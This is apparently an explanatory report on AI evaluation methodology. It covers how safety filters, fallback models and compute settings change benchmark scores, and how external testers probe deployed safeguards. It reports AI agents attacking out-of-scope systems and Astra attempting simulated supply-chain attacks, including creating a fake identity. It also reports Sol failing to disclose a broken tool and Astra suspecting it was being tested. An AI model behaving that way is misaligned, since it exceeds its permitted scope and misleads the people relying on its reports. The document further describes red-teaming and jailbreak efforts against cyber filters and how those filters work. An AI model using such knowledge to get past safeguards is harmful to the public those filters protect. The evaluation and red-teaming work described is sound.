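The silent version measures what Astra does when it has to work out the limits for itself. In a group of runs that were more likely to lead to violations, its reasoning considered the scope every time. The explicit version measures how well Astra obeys a clear rule. The explicit rate is more relevant to a company that always gives its agents precise limits, while the silent rate is relevant to the many users who write vague instructions. An evaluator who reported only one of these rates could make Astra seem either fairly dangerous or almost completely obedient.

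Agents don't always stay within explicit limits. UK AISI began another cyber exercise on 25 July 2026. The task prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. According to OpenAI, agents still exceeded the scope in some cases. UK AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. We can't calculate a rate without the total number of runs, but these events show that Astra's 0.4% may not apply to other models or exercises.

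Astra also often flagged its environment as a possible simulation, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced the model's actions. Evaluators who vary the instructions can check whether each wording also changes how often the model mentions being tested. If it does, the wording may have affected the result both directly and by changing how likely the model was to treat the task as a test.

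### Reasoning effort and token budgets

After controlling the model and the text, evaluators still have to choose how much computing power the model can use. Reasoning effort labels are not comparable between models. At medium effort, for example, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's. Evaluators who want a fair comparison can also report how many tokens each model used.

A higher effort setting doesn't always give a better score. On Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than maximum. The first version of Anthropic's system card wrongly named maximum effort, so an evaluator who followed it to reproduce the best result would have used the wrong setting.

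Evaluators sometimes get a setting that users won't have. UK AISI tested Astra on mathematics without letting it write any reasoning. Astra's time horizon, a measure based on how long problems take humans, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. OpenAI does not plan to offer users this setting, so the result does not describe the product they will use, but it helps in judging how much a model could do without leaving a trace that monitors can read.

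A token budget limits how much text an agent can read and write before the test stops it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) measured the effect of this limit on up to 12 models, using seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and computer security. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with particularly large gains in computer security and software, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Tasks that take human experts longer also required more tokens.

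Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. A single low limit therefore holds back the newest models most and, as UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out, makes progress at the frontier look slower than it is. Earlier work with Irregular, described in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in computer security.

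A time budget can also hide bad behaviour, because a run may end before the agent completes an attack. UK AISI divided Astra's simulated attacks into stages, one of which was creating a fake identity. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that some runs used up their budget at that stage, so more might have reached the later stages if UK AISI had let them continue.

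Evaluators can find out whether the budget matters by recording why each run ended. If most agents finish or give up well before the limit, a larger budget will probably change little. If many are still working when they reach it, the score is only a lower bound. Repeating some tasks with two or three budgets shows how quickly the score is still rising.

### Sampling, tools and context length

Sampling settings determine how each token is chosen from the probabilities the model assigns. A higher temperature makes less likely tokens more common, so answers to the same prompt vary more. This can raise the model's score when an evaluator allows many attempts and counts any success, and lower it when the model gets only one attempt.

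Some servers ignore the requested temperature. Mei and colleagues tested for this by sending each endpoint 20 prompts at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1, then comparing the first 16 tokens of the answers. Of the 36 endpoints they fully checked, they classified six as ignoring the setting. This check needs few requests and could keep an evaluator from reporting a temperature that the server never used.

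Servers may also apply defaults that the evaluator didn't request. Mei and colleagues had found earlier that the developer of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, applies a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own endpoint. This penalty makes the model less likely to reuse words. When they left such penalties out of their calibration, their test wrongly flagged the developer's endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them without the penalty tests a slightly different configuration from the developer's.

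Evaluators also need to confirm that every tool works. If a search tool fails silently, a test of research ability can end up measuring honesty instead. OpenAI deliberately gave its models tasks that normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention the problem in its final answer ten times as often as Astra. An evaluator who didn't know the tool was broken might have accepted an invented answer or marked the model down for the tool's failure. Running a simple task with a known answer through each tool before the main test would catch most such faults.

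Context length matters most in long agent runs. When the history no longer fits, the scaffold has to drop or summarise earlier messages, which may remove an instruction limiting the systems the agent is allowed to attack. If the agent then attacks a forbidden system, it may have ignored the instruction or may no longer have had it. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by saving the exact text of every request and checking what remained of the instruction when the agent acted.

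## Scoring requests that filters block or send to another model

Even with the right checkpoint and known settings, the model may not answer every question, because a filter can block a request or pass it to a weaker model. The evaluator then has to decide how to score the result. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, show how much this decision can matter. They have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

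### One model under two names

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explained that the company gave the model two names because of the safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Mythos 5, which had the cyber filters off, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

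Fable 5 performs as Mythos 5 does unless a filter triggers, in which case an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic therefore described Fable 5's overall behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's.

The name Mythos 5 doesn't always refer to the same configuration. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version with the biology and chemistry filters off but the cyber filters on. Its launch post called this version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another. An evaluator offered "Mythos" needs to ask which filters are off.

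Anthropic has kept the two names for later versions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as again one model with different safeguards. Security professionals and life scientists apply for Mythos 5.1 through separate programmes, and all the safeguards outside the life scientists' field still apply to them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the same arrangement in November.

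### How the cyber filter works

Fable 5's cyber filter has two stages. The first is a probe, a classifier that screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Conversations the probe flags go to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cyber requests and answers. The results of both stages together determine whether the filter blocks a flagged conversation. This saves computing power because the slower second stage runs only on those conversations.

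Anthropic weighted the filter's training data towards long agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. Many cyber benchmarks consist of such tasks, so they are especially likely to trigger the filter. The filter also blocks work that could help either attackers or defenders.

A test can set off a filter even if the evaluator's question is harmless. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. If an evaluator asks about a log file, the file's contents could therefore cause a switch. According to the same page, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can also fall back to Opus 4.8, so the problem isn't limited to Fable.

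Evaluators can trigger another filter by how they word their prompts. Many scaffolds ask the model to write out its reasoning in a scratchpad or a labelled field before it answers. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists this as a common cause of refusals. The filter treats the request as an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these refusals and tells developers to change the prompt instead. An evaluator who reuses an old scaffold could lose many answers this way, even on a test of history or arithmetic.

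### What happens after a flag

Once the filter has flagged a request to Fable 5, the result depends on where the request came from:

| Where the tester sends the request | What happens after a flag | What the tester is told |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers (Opus 4.8 at launch) | A notice names the model |
| Programming interface, default setting | The service blocks the request | The response gives a reason and usually a category, such as "cyber" |
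| Programming interface, fallback switched on | A fallback model answers | The response names the model that answered |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the tester can't change this | The session log records the switch |

Two evaluators could therefore send Fable 5 the same question on the same day, and one could get an answer while the other gets a refusal. The result can also depend on which company hosts the model. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the institute's Inspect testing software, notes that Anthropic's fallback option works only on Anthropic's own interface. When a test runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning, so the same test command can produce blocked answers instead of answers from Opus.

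The programming interface returns refusals as successful responses, so software that counts only errors will miss them. A refusal can come from a filter or from Fable itself. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that both kinds have the same stop reason and that the category shows which filter blocked the request. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model or a filter refused has to save the category as well as the stop reason.

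### A formula for a rerouted score

Suppose that a product sends a share q of the tasks to a fallback model. If the main model's score is A and the fallback model's score is B, then the product's score is roughly

(1 − q) × A + q × B.

For example, if the main model scores 80%, the fallback model scores 60%, and the filters reroute 10% of tasks, the product scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78%.

Evaluators have to measure q in the test itself. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of ordinary users' sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index of ten benchmarks, mostly on science questions. The share was only 2% on one of these benchmarks, which covers professional work.

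For a benchmark that gives each task equal weight, q also has to be a share of tasks rather than tokens. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. This doesn't show that the share had halved since Fable 5, because a rerouted task may need more or fewer tokens than the rest.

### When the flagged tasks are different

The formula assumes that the flagged tasks are as difficult as the others. But filters flag tasks in particular subjects, and within those subjects they may flag the most advanced work.

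In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, the filters flag 40, which are much harder than the rest. The table shows how many tasks each model could solve with the filters off.

| | 60 unflagged tasks | 40 flagged tasks | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Fallback model | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The formula predicts 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62%, but the product solves 54 unflagged tasks with the main model and 2 flagged tasks with the fallback model, so it scores 56%. The prediction is too high because the fallback model's average includes many easy tasks that the product sends to the main model. If the flagged tasks were easier than the others, the prediction could be too low.

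The formula becomes exact if A is the main model's score on only the unflagged tasks and B is the fallback model's score on the flagged ones. An evaluator needs a record of which tasks the filters flagged to calculate these scores.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results on SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). Fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The published percentages imply that 32 of those 195 tasks (16%) succeeded. Of the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone, 28 (42%) succeeded. This gap may come partly from the weaker fallback models and partly from the flagged tasks being harder. Only a run with the filters off would show how much each contributed.

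### When the switch comes in the middle of a task

The formula also assumes that one model does all of each task, but agents often work for a while before a filter reacts. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, examined Fable 5.1's refusals in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands.

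A fallback model that takes over at this point continues the stronger model's unfinished work. It may do better than it would have done alone, because the stronger model has already found the right approach, or worse, because it lacks the reasoning behind some of the stronger model's steps. Opus models can't read Fable's saved reasoning, so Anthropic's servers remove it from the conversation before Opus takes over.

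What the fallback model receives can depend on whether the evaluator asks the server to stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as the model has written it. According to Anthropic, if the filter interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model receives the text written so far and continues from there. Without streaming, the server discards the unfinished answer and the fallback model starts over.

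For about an hour after a fallback, the server may also send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. If one step early in a long task is flagged, Opus can end up handling many harmless steps after it. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this behaviour, so the server may switch back to Fable partway through the task. Two runs of the same task could therefore involve different mixtures of the models, even if the filter flagged the same step in both.

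For Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks, the organisers tried to separate the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those on which Opus 4.8 took over. The pass rates were 22.8% and 17.6% respectively, and 22.0% overall, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article that compares how several testers handled the filters. The article also puts the share of refused tasks at about 35%. That share would make the overall rate about 21.0%, so the organisers may have counted refusals and switches differently.

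### An illustration with ExploitBench

Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, show how widely one model's possible scores can differ. The benchmark divides building an exploit into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The model earns a flag for each step and can take up to 300 turns, where a turn is usually a message or an action.

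Anthropic ran the test with all safeguards off. Mythos 5 captured 78% of the available flags, and Opus 4.8 captured 40%. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. It published no ExploitBench score for Fable 5, so the following scores are illustrative, not measured.

If Opus 4.8 had done the whole of every flagged task, q would be 407 ÷ 410, or 99.3%, and the product would have scored

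(3 ÷ 410) × 78 + (407 ÷ 410) × 40 ≈ 40%.

The result would have changed by less than one percentage point even if the three unflagged attempts had captured every flag or none.

Opus 4.8 would have taken over after about 27 turns, though, and Mythos 5's early work might have helped it score more than 40%. The score could also be lower, because Opus 4.8 scored 40% with its safeguards off, and ordinary customers get it with safeguards on. Anthropic recommends that people who need a model for such tasks use Opus 4.8 through its programme for verified security professionals. For customers outside the programme, Opus 4.8 might refuse some of the tasks too.

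Without a fallback, only the flags Fable captured before the block would count. Twenty-seven turns are 9% of the maximum, and the model would have used them mostly on the early steps. Anthropic claims in its launch post that the filters stop Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, which suggests a score close to zero. Nobody outside the company can calculate the score, because the published figures don't include how many flags Fable captured before the filters reacted.

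| What happens after a flag | Score on ExploitBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the filters are off (Mythos 5) | 78%, measured |
| Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, does the whole task | About 40%, calculated |
| Opus 4.8 takes over partway | Unknown, possibly above or below 40% |
| The service blocks the task | Unknown, probably far below 40% |

All four rows concern the same weights. The first row describes what a vetted partner can use, or what a thief would get by stealing them. The third is closest to what a Claude app user experiences, and the fourth to what a developer experiences with the API on its default setting.

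Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 of the 16 flags per attempt, or 67%. The published 78% is higher, probably because Anthropic calculated it over three attempts at each flaw and counted a flag if any of them captured it. To estimate the result of a single attempt, an evaluator should apply the formula to the averages. With 10.75 flags for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Opus 4.8, the product would capture about 5.6 flags per attempt.

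### Ways to score a blocked item

An evaluator who meets a blocked request can choose among several scoring rules, and each gives the score a different meaning.

| Rule | What the score then measures |
|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | How often the named model completes a task for a user without a fallback |
| Count the fallback model's answer | How often the whole product completes a task |
| Count it as a refusal | How often the system declines, whether or not the model could have done the task |
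| Treat it as missing | How well the model does on the tasks that the filters let through |
| Report it separately | Success, failure and blocking as three rates, with no single score |

Counting blocks as failures is reasonable for someone choosing a product, because a blocked answer is no use to a customer, but it is a poor way to measure ability. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8 because Fable 5 refused so many questions about biology and computer security. When Vals AI calculated the results with every refusal counted as a failure, Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. This drop is not evidence that Fable 5 knows less science than the 93 models ranked above it.

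The two GPQA scores differ by 37.6 percentage points, which is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filters flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. They flagged at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.6% correctly by itself. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%, which suggests that on those questions it was about as accurate as the blended score implies.

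A blended score has the opposite weakness: it credits one model with another's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, Fable 5 scored 53% and Opus 4.8 came second, more than seven points behind. Artificial Analysis noted that Opus had answered 9% of the questions for Fable. If Opus got all of these right, Fable itself answered only 44% of the test correctly, which is close to the score of Opus alone. If Opus got them all wrong, Fable earned the full 53%. Artificial Analysis disclosed the fallback, but a reader who sees only the ranking can't tell how much it raised Fable's score.

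Treating blocked items as missing inflates the score if the filters block the hardest tasks, as in Ana's test. The table compares this rule with the others using Vals AI's counts for Fable 5.1. The last column is the model's unassisted successes divided by its unassisted tasks.

| Benchmark | Fallback answers count | Fallback counts as failure | Tasks with fallback left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
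| SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On Terminal-Bench, the choice of scoring rule matters little because the fallback models helped with only 23 of 267 tasks. On SRE Bench, the highest score across the rules is almost four times the lowest. The 41.8% score covers only 67 tasks and leaves out the harder ones, which other models are still scored on. To compare Fable 5.1 fairly with another model under this rule, an evaluator would score both on the same 67 tasks.

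Evaluators count a block as a refusal mainly in safeguard tests, where stopping a harmful request is the desired result. Doing the same in a propensity test is misleading. If a filter stops an agent just before it might have attacked a forbidden system, the evaluator doesn't know what the model would have done next, so recording good behaviour would credit the model for something the filter did.

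Reporting blocked tasks separately loses the least information. Readers who know how many tasks were blocked, and how many of those the fallback model solved, can calculate the score under any of the other rules. But leaderboards need one number per model, so Vals AI published one main score and explained how it would change under another rule, which gives readers most of the benefit.

A developer may apply different scoring rules to models in the same table. In its launch post for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, and that Fable 5 scored 17.1%. According to a footnote, Fable 5 got zero on tasks where its filters intervened, whereas an Opus model completed any such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the different scoring rules. Anthropic didn't give the number of interventions,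 so readers can't work out how much.

The same launch post gives a more useful comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both have the same weights, so the five-point gap is an estimate of how much the filters lower an ordinary user's score on this test, apart from random variation between runs.

### Keeping track of blocks during a test

The scoring rule sometimes comes from a software default rather than a deliberate choice. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer. The agent usually stops, and Inspect then scores the task, typically as zero. UK AISI warns that such a zero looks exactly like a real failure.

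Inspect has two options that avoid this. One reports each refusal as an error, which distinguishes it from a failed attempt. By default, the first error stops the test, so evaluators usually need to change a second setting to run the remaining tasks. The other option turns on Anthropic's fallback and records which model produced each answer, even when an earlier flag sent the request straight to the fallback model.

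Some scaffolds retry refused requests. A few retries can help if the filter blocked the request by chance, but they also change what the test measures. A model with four chances to get past a filter will complete more tasks than a model with one, so every model in a comparison has to get the same number of retries.

If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic's interface returns the original refusal, so the score could depend on how busy the servers were or how many tasks the evaluator ran at once. The fallback setting also doesn't automatically apply to requests from helper agents that the main agent starts. In both cases, an evaluator who assumes that the fallback covers every task may be recording some blocks as failures. Counting refusals and fallback answers separately would reveal the problem.

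### How changes to the filters changed the scores

Scores for Fable 5 also depend on the date of the test. Anthropic suspended access to the model on 12 June 2026, after the US government restricted its export over national security concerns. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name but with a new cyber filter. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes that some routine coding and debugging would now fall back to Opus 4.8.

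Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested the model before and after the change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports the results:

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: diagnosing faults from operating data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults. Mercor attributed it to the new filter, which flags more harmless programming requests. The pattern supports this, because a general problem with the model or the servers would probably have lowered the other two scores too. But Mercor didn't report how many tasks fell back to another model, so the evidence for the cause is indirect.

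Fable 5's lower scores for finding faults may come from a change in filtering rather than a change in its weights. To distinguish the two, anyone who repeats an old test on a filtered product needs the share of blocked or rerouted tasks from both dates.

Anthropic later loosened the filters. By September, the biology filters reacted 85% less often to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Fable 5.1 could also search for software flaws, though it still couldn't develop exploits for them. Anthropic expected the new cyber filters to intervene about 60% less often in an average Claude Code session. In its own tests, it rerouted cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8 and biology tasks to the newer Opus 5.

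The formula then needs a separate term for each fallback model. If the filters send a share q₁ of the tasks to a model that scores B₁ on them, and a share q₂ to a model that scores B₂, the product's score is

(1 − q₁ − q₂) × A + q₁ × B₁ + q₂ × B₂,

where A is again the main model's score on the tasks it keeps. A comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can therefore reflect new weights, more precise filters and a better fallback model all at once. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 on tasks where neither has active filters would isolate the change in the weights.

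### OpenAI's routers

OpenAI built routing into ChatGPT for reasons that had little to do with safety. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router considered the type of conversation, how difficult the question was, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which answers users preferred and when they switched models by hand. Once users reached their usage limits, ChatGPT switched them to smaller models.

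Developers who used the API chose a GPT-5 model themselves, so a test through the API measured a single model. A test through ChatGPT measured a mixture of models that could change with the wording of a question. An evaluator who added "think carefully" to every prompt might have raised the score by improving the model's reasoning, by sending more questions to the stronger model, or both.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also route some conversations for safety reasons. If the system detected signs of acute distress, for example, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected another one. The company said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. With Fable, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, but OpenAI routed these conversations to a model it expected to handle them better. An evaluator who tested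 only the fast model could therefore have underestimated how well ChatGPT handled them.

OpenAI handled flagged requests differently in GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. It acknowledged that its filters would interfere with some harmless work, so ChatGPT and Codex let users retry the prompt on a less capable model. The share of tasks rerouted in a test therefore depends on how often the evaluator accepts the retry. Evaluators who always accept it measure the two models together, and would have to decline it every time to measure GPT-5.6 with its blocks.

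OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-5.6's answers to disallowed requests without the system-level safeguards, to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. These tests therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT users would have a request blocked.

OpenAI can also restrict GPT-6 Astra without switching models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra itself to apply the stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts, so an evaluator would not detect this restriction by checking which model answered. The evaluator could instead send the same borderline requests from the test account and from a new account with no history of suspicious requests. If the test account gets clearly more refusals, the evaluator can ask OpenAI whether it has flagged the account.

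## Testing the safeguards in the form that will ship

In a safeguard test, the evaluator measures the whole system, including its filters, and records what got through and how much effort it took. If the developer changes any part of the system, the result may no longer hold.

Testers distinguish task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to do one forbidden thing, from universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in a subject without a redesign for each. OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks because serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of model turns, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would soon find it too much work.

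### Why the results expire

A developer can update its filters without retraining the model. Anthropic calls its harmful-request results for Fable 5 a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June 2026, because it updates filters and system prompts on a different schedule from its models. In that snapshot, Fable 5 gave harmful help on about 3.1% of harmful test requests sent through the API without a system prompt, and on 1.5% with the near-final system prompt for claude.ai.

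The developer may also change what the filters are supposed to block. In June, a tester could count it as a bypass if Fable 5 pointed out a security flaw in someone's source code. By September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to do this for anyone.

A result can become outdated even if the product stays the same, because attackers improve. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Even if a product withstood every attack in January, that result doesn't show whether it can withstand the new technique.

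### GPT-5.5's unverified final safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, although UK AISI had found that it could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep such abilities from ordinary users. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes UK AISI's tests of those safeguards.

UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in agent tasks with several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration issue, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI did not explain the issue in the card.

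OpenAI said it remained committed to working with UK AISI. It also reported that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak found in separate campaigns by outside experts. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed a set of known attacks, but it doesn't show how long UK AISI's experts would have needed to find a new one. OpenAI did not say whether the blocked jailbreaks included the one UK AISI had found.

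Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It acknowledged that the updated safeguards might work and that account monitoring added protection. The criticism of the missing check is fair, because UK AISI's six-hour figure applies to safeguards that OpenAI later changed, and the institute had no corresponding figure for the ones that shipped.

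For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI and UK AISI went through several rounds of testing and fixing. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some allowed the model to complete long agent tasks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. An ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer to find the jailbreaks, because UK AISI could see the exact wording of the rules and the filters' decisions in real time.

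OpenAI's own automated search shows what fixing a known attack can achieve. The company measured its strongest universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws:

| Condition | Share of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

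The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, so the later drop came from the safeguards. But the 0% applies only to this attack. UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI fixed earlier ones.

### What testers found in Fable 5's safeguards

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said it expected the cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI received the final launch version and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an agent task, but UK AISI could not reliably get the model through a complete long task. Testing was still under way when Fable 5 launched.

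UK AISI called these results interim. It had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so it warned that the time it spent did not measure the safeguards' relative strength and was not comparable with its tests of other models. The times reported for Fable 5 ("a few hours") and GPT-5.5 ("six hours") therefore don't show which system had stronger safeguards. They also describe different kinds of success, since the GPT-5.5 figure is for a jailbreak that already worked in agent tasks.

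The effort needed to break a model's safeguards can be a useful measure when the conditions are similar. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so recording only whether each one could be broken would have hidden this progress.

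Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran two contests with rewards for successful jailbreaks. Participants in the public contest attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, while those in the private contest attacked Fable 5 itself. Three private firms, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE, mostly tested a similarly protected Opus 4.8, and an unnamed partner tested Fable 5's final safeguards.

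| Tester | Effort reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones, on simpler tasks |
| Private contest | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five more trying UK AISI's automated technique | A working exploit for one Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
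| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Not stated | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

Anthropic listed several limitations of the contests. Participants could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after being blocked. Identity checks and the short duration reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5. The safeguards on Opus 4.8 were similar to Fable 5's but not identical.

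The 100,000 attempts also took less work than one might expect. They averaged about 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick tries. A tester can't use the 2,000 failures to reliably estimate the chance that the next attack will fail, because attackers learn from earlier attempts, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it.

Anthropic's own automated attacker filled some of these gaps. It targeted Fable 5 directly, could rewind after a block, and had up to 400 turns per run. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger against that attacker. But the attacker was a version of Opus 4.7, and a more capable model or a human expert might do better.

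The unnamed partner's perfect result covers the same kind of request that UK AISI got past the safeguards within hours. Both results can be correct, because the partner used public jailbreaks and UK AISI developed a new one. Testing with public jailbreaks shows whether the product resists people who copy attacks from the internet, but not how well it will withstand a skilled attacker.

### When a stand-in model is informative

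A stand-in lets a developer invite many strangers to attack new filters without giving them its strongest model. Their findings apply best to the parts that both systems share. In these tests, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same second-stage classifier, so an attack that got past it on Opus 4.8 would be worth trying on Fable 5.

Anthropic had to train a separate first-stage probe for Opus 4.8, though on the same data, because internal activity differs between models. The models' trained refusals may differ too. Even if the public failed to break into Opus 4.8, Fable 5 might still have had a weakness in its probe or its refusals.

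A stand-in must also be able to do the forbidden task, or a tester could mistake its incompetence for successful protection. Anthropic therefore chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. But that makes the stand-in a poor guide to the damage a jailbreak could do. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of trials on Anthropic's Firefox test, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. A jailbreak that yields mostly broken exploits from Opus 4.8 could therefore yield working ones from Fable 5.

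Even an earlier version of the same safeguards is an imperfect substitute for the version that ships. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version, then needed five days to make it work against the launch configuration. If the firm had stopped testing before the update, its result would have made the launch safeguards look easier to defeat than they were.

Two products with the same weights may also need separate tests. OpenAI treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI still tests Pro separately where the extra computing power could change the risks or the safeguards needed.

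Testers can check how well a stand-in represents the final product by running a sample of attacks on both, including some that nearly succeeded. If the outcomes usually match, testers should give more weight to the cheaper tests on the stand-in. They still need to run some attacks on the final product, especially on the parts that the stand-in doesn't share.

### How quickly the Fable 5 results aged

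Fable 5's launch safeguards were in public use for only three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US imposed export restrictions because Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and considered the bypass minor.

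Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the company's announcement gives no figures for effort or success rates. Still, CAISI had tested the new safeguards before the public got them, which UK AISI had been unable to do with GPT-5.5. Anthropic also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks so that others can test them independently.

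UK AISI's June findings and the contest results describe the old filters. The new filter targeted one kind of behaviour, so many of those findings may still have applied in July, but nobody could know which without repeating the attacks.

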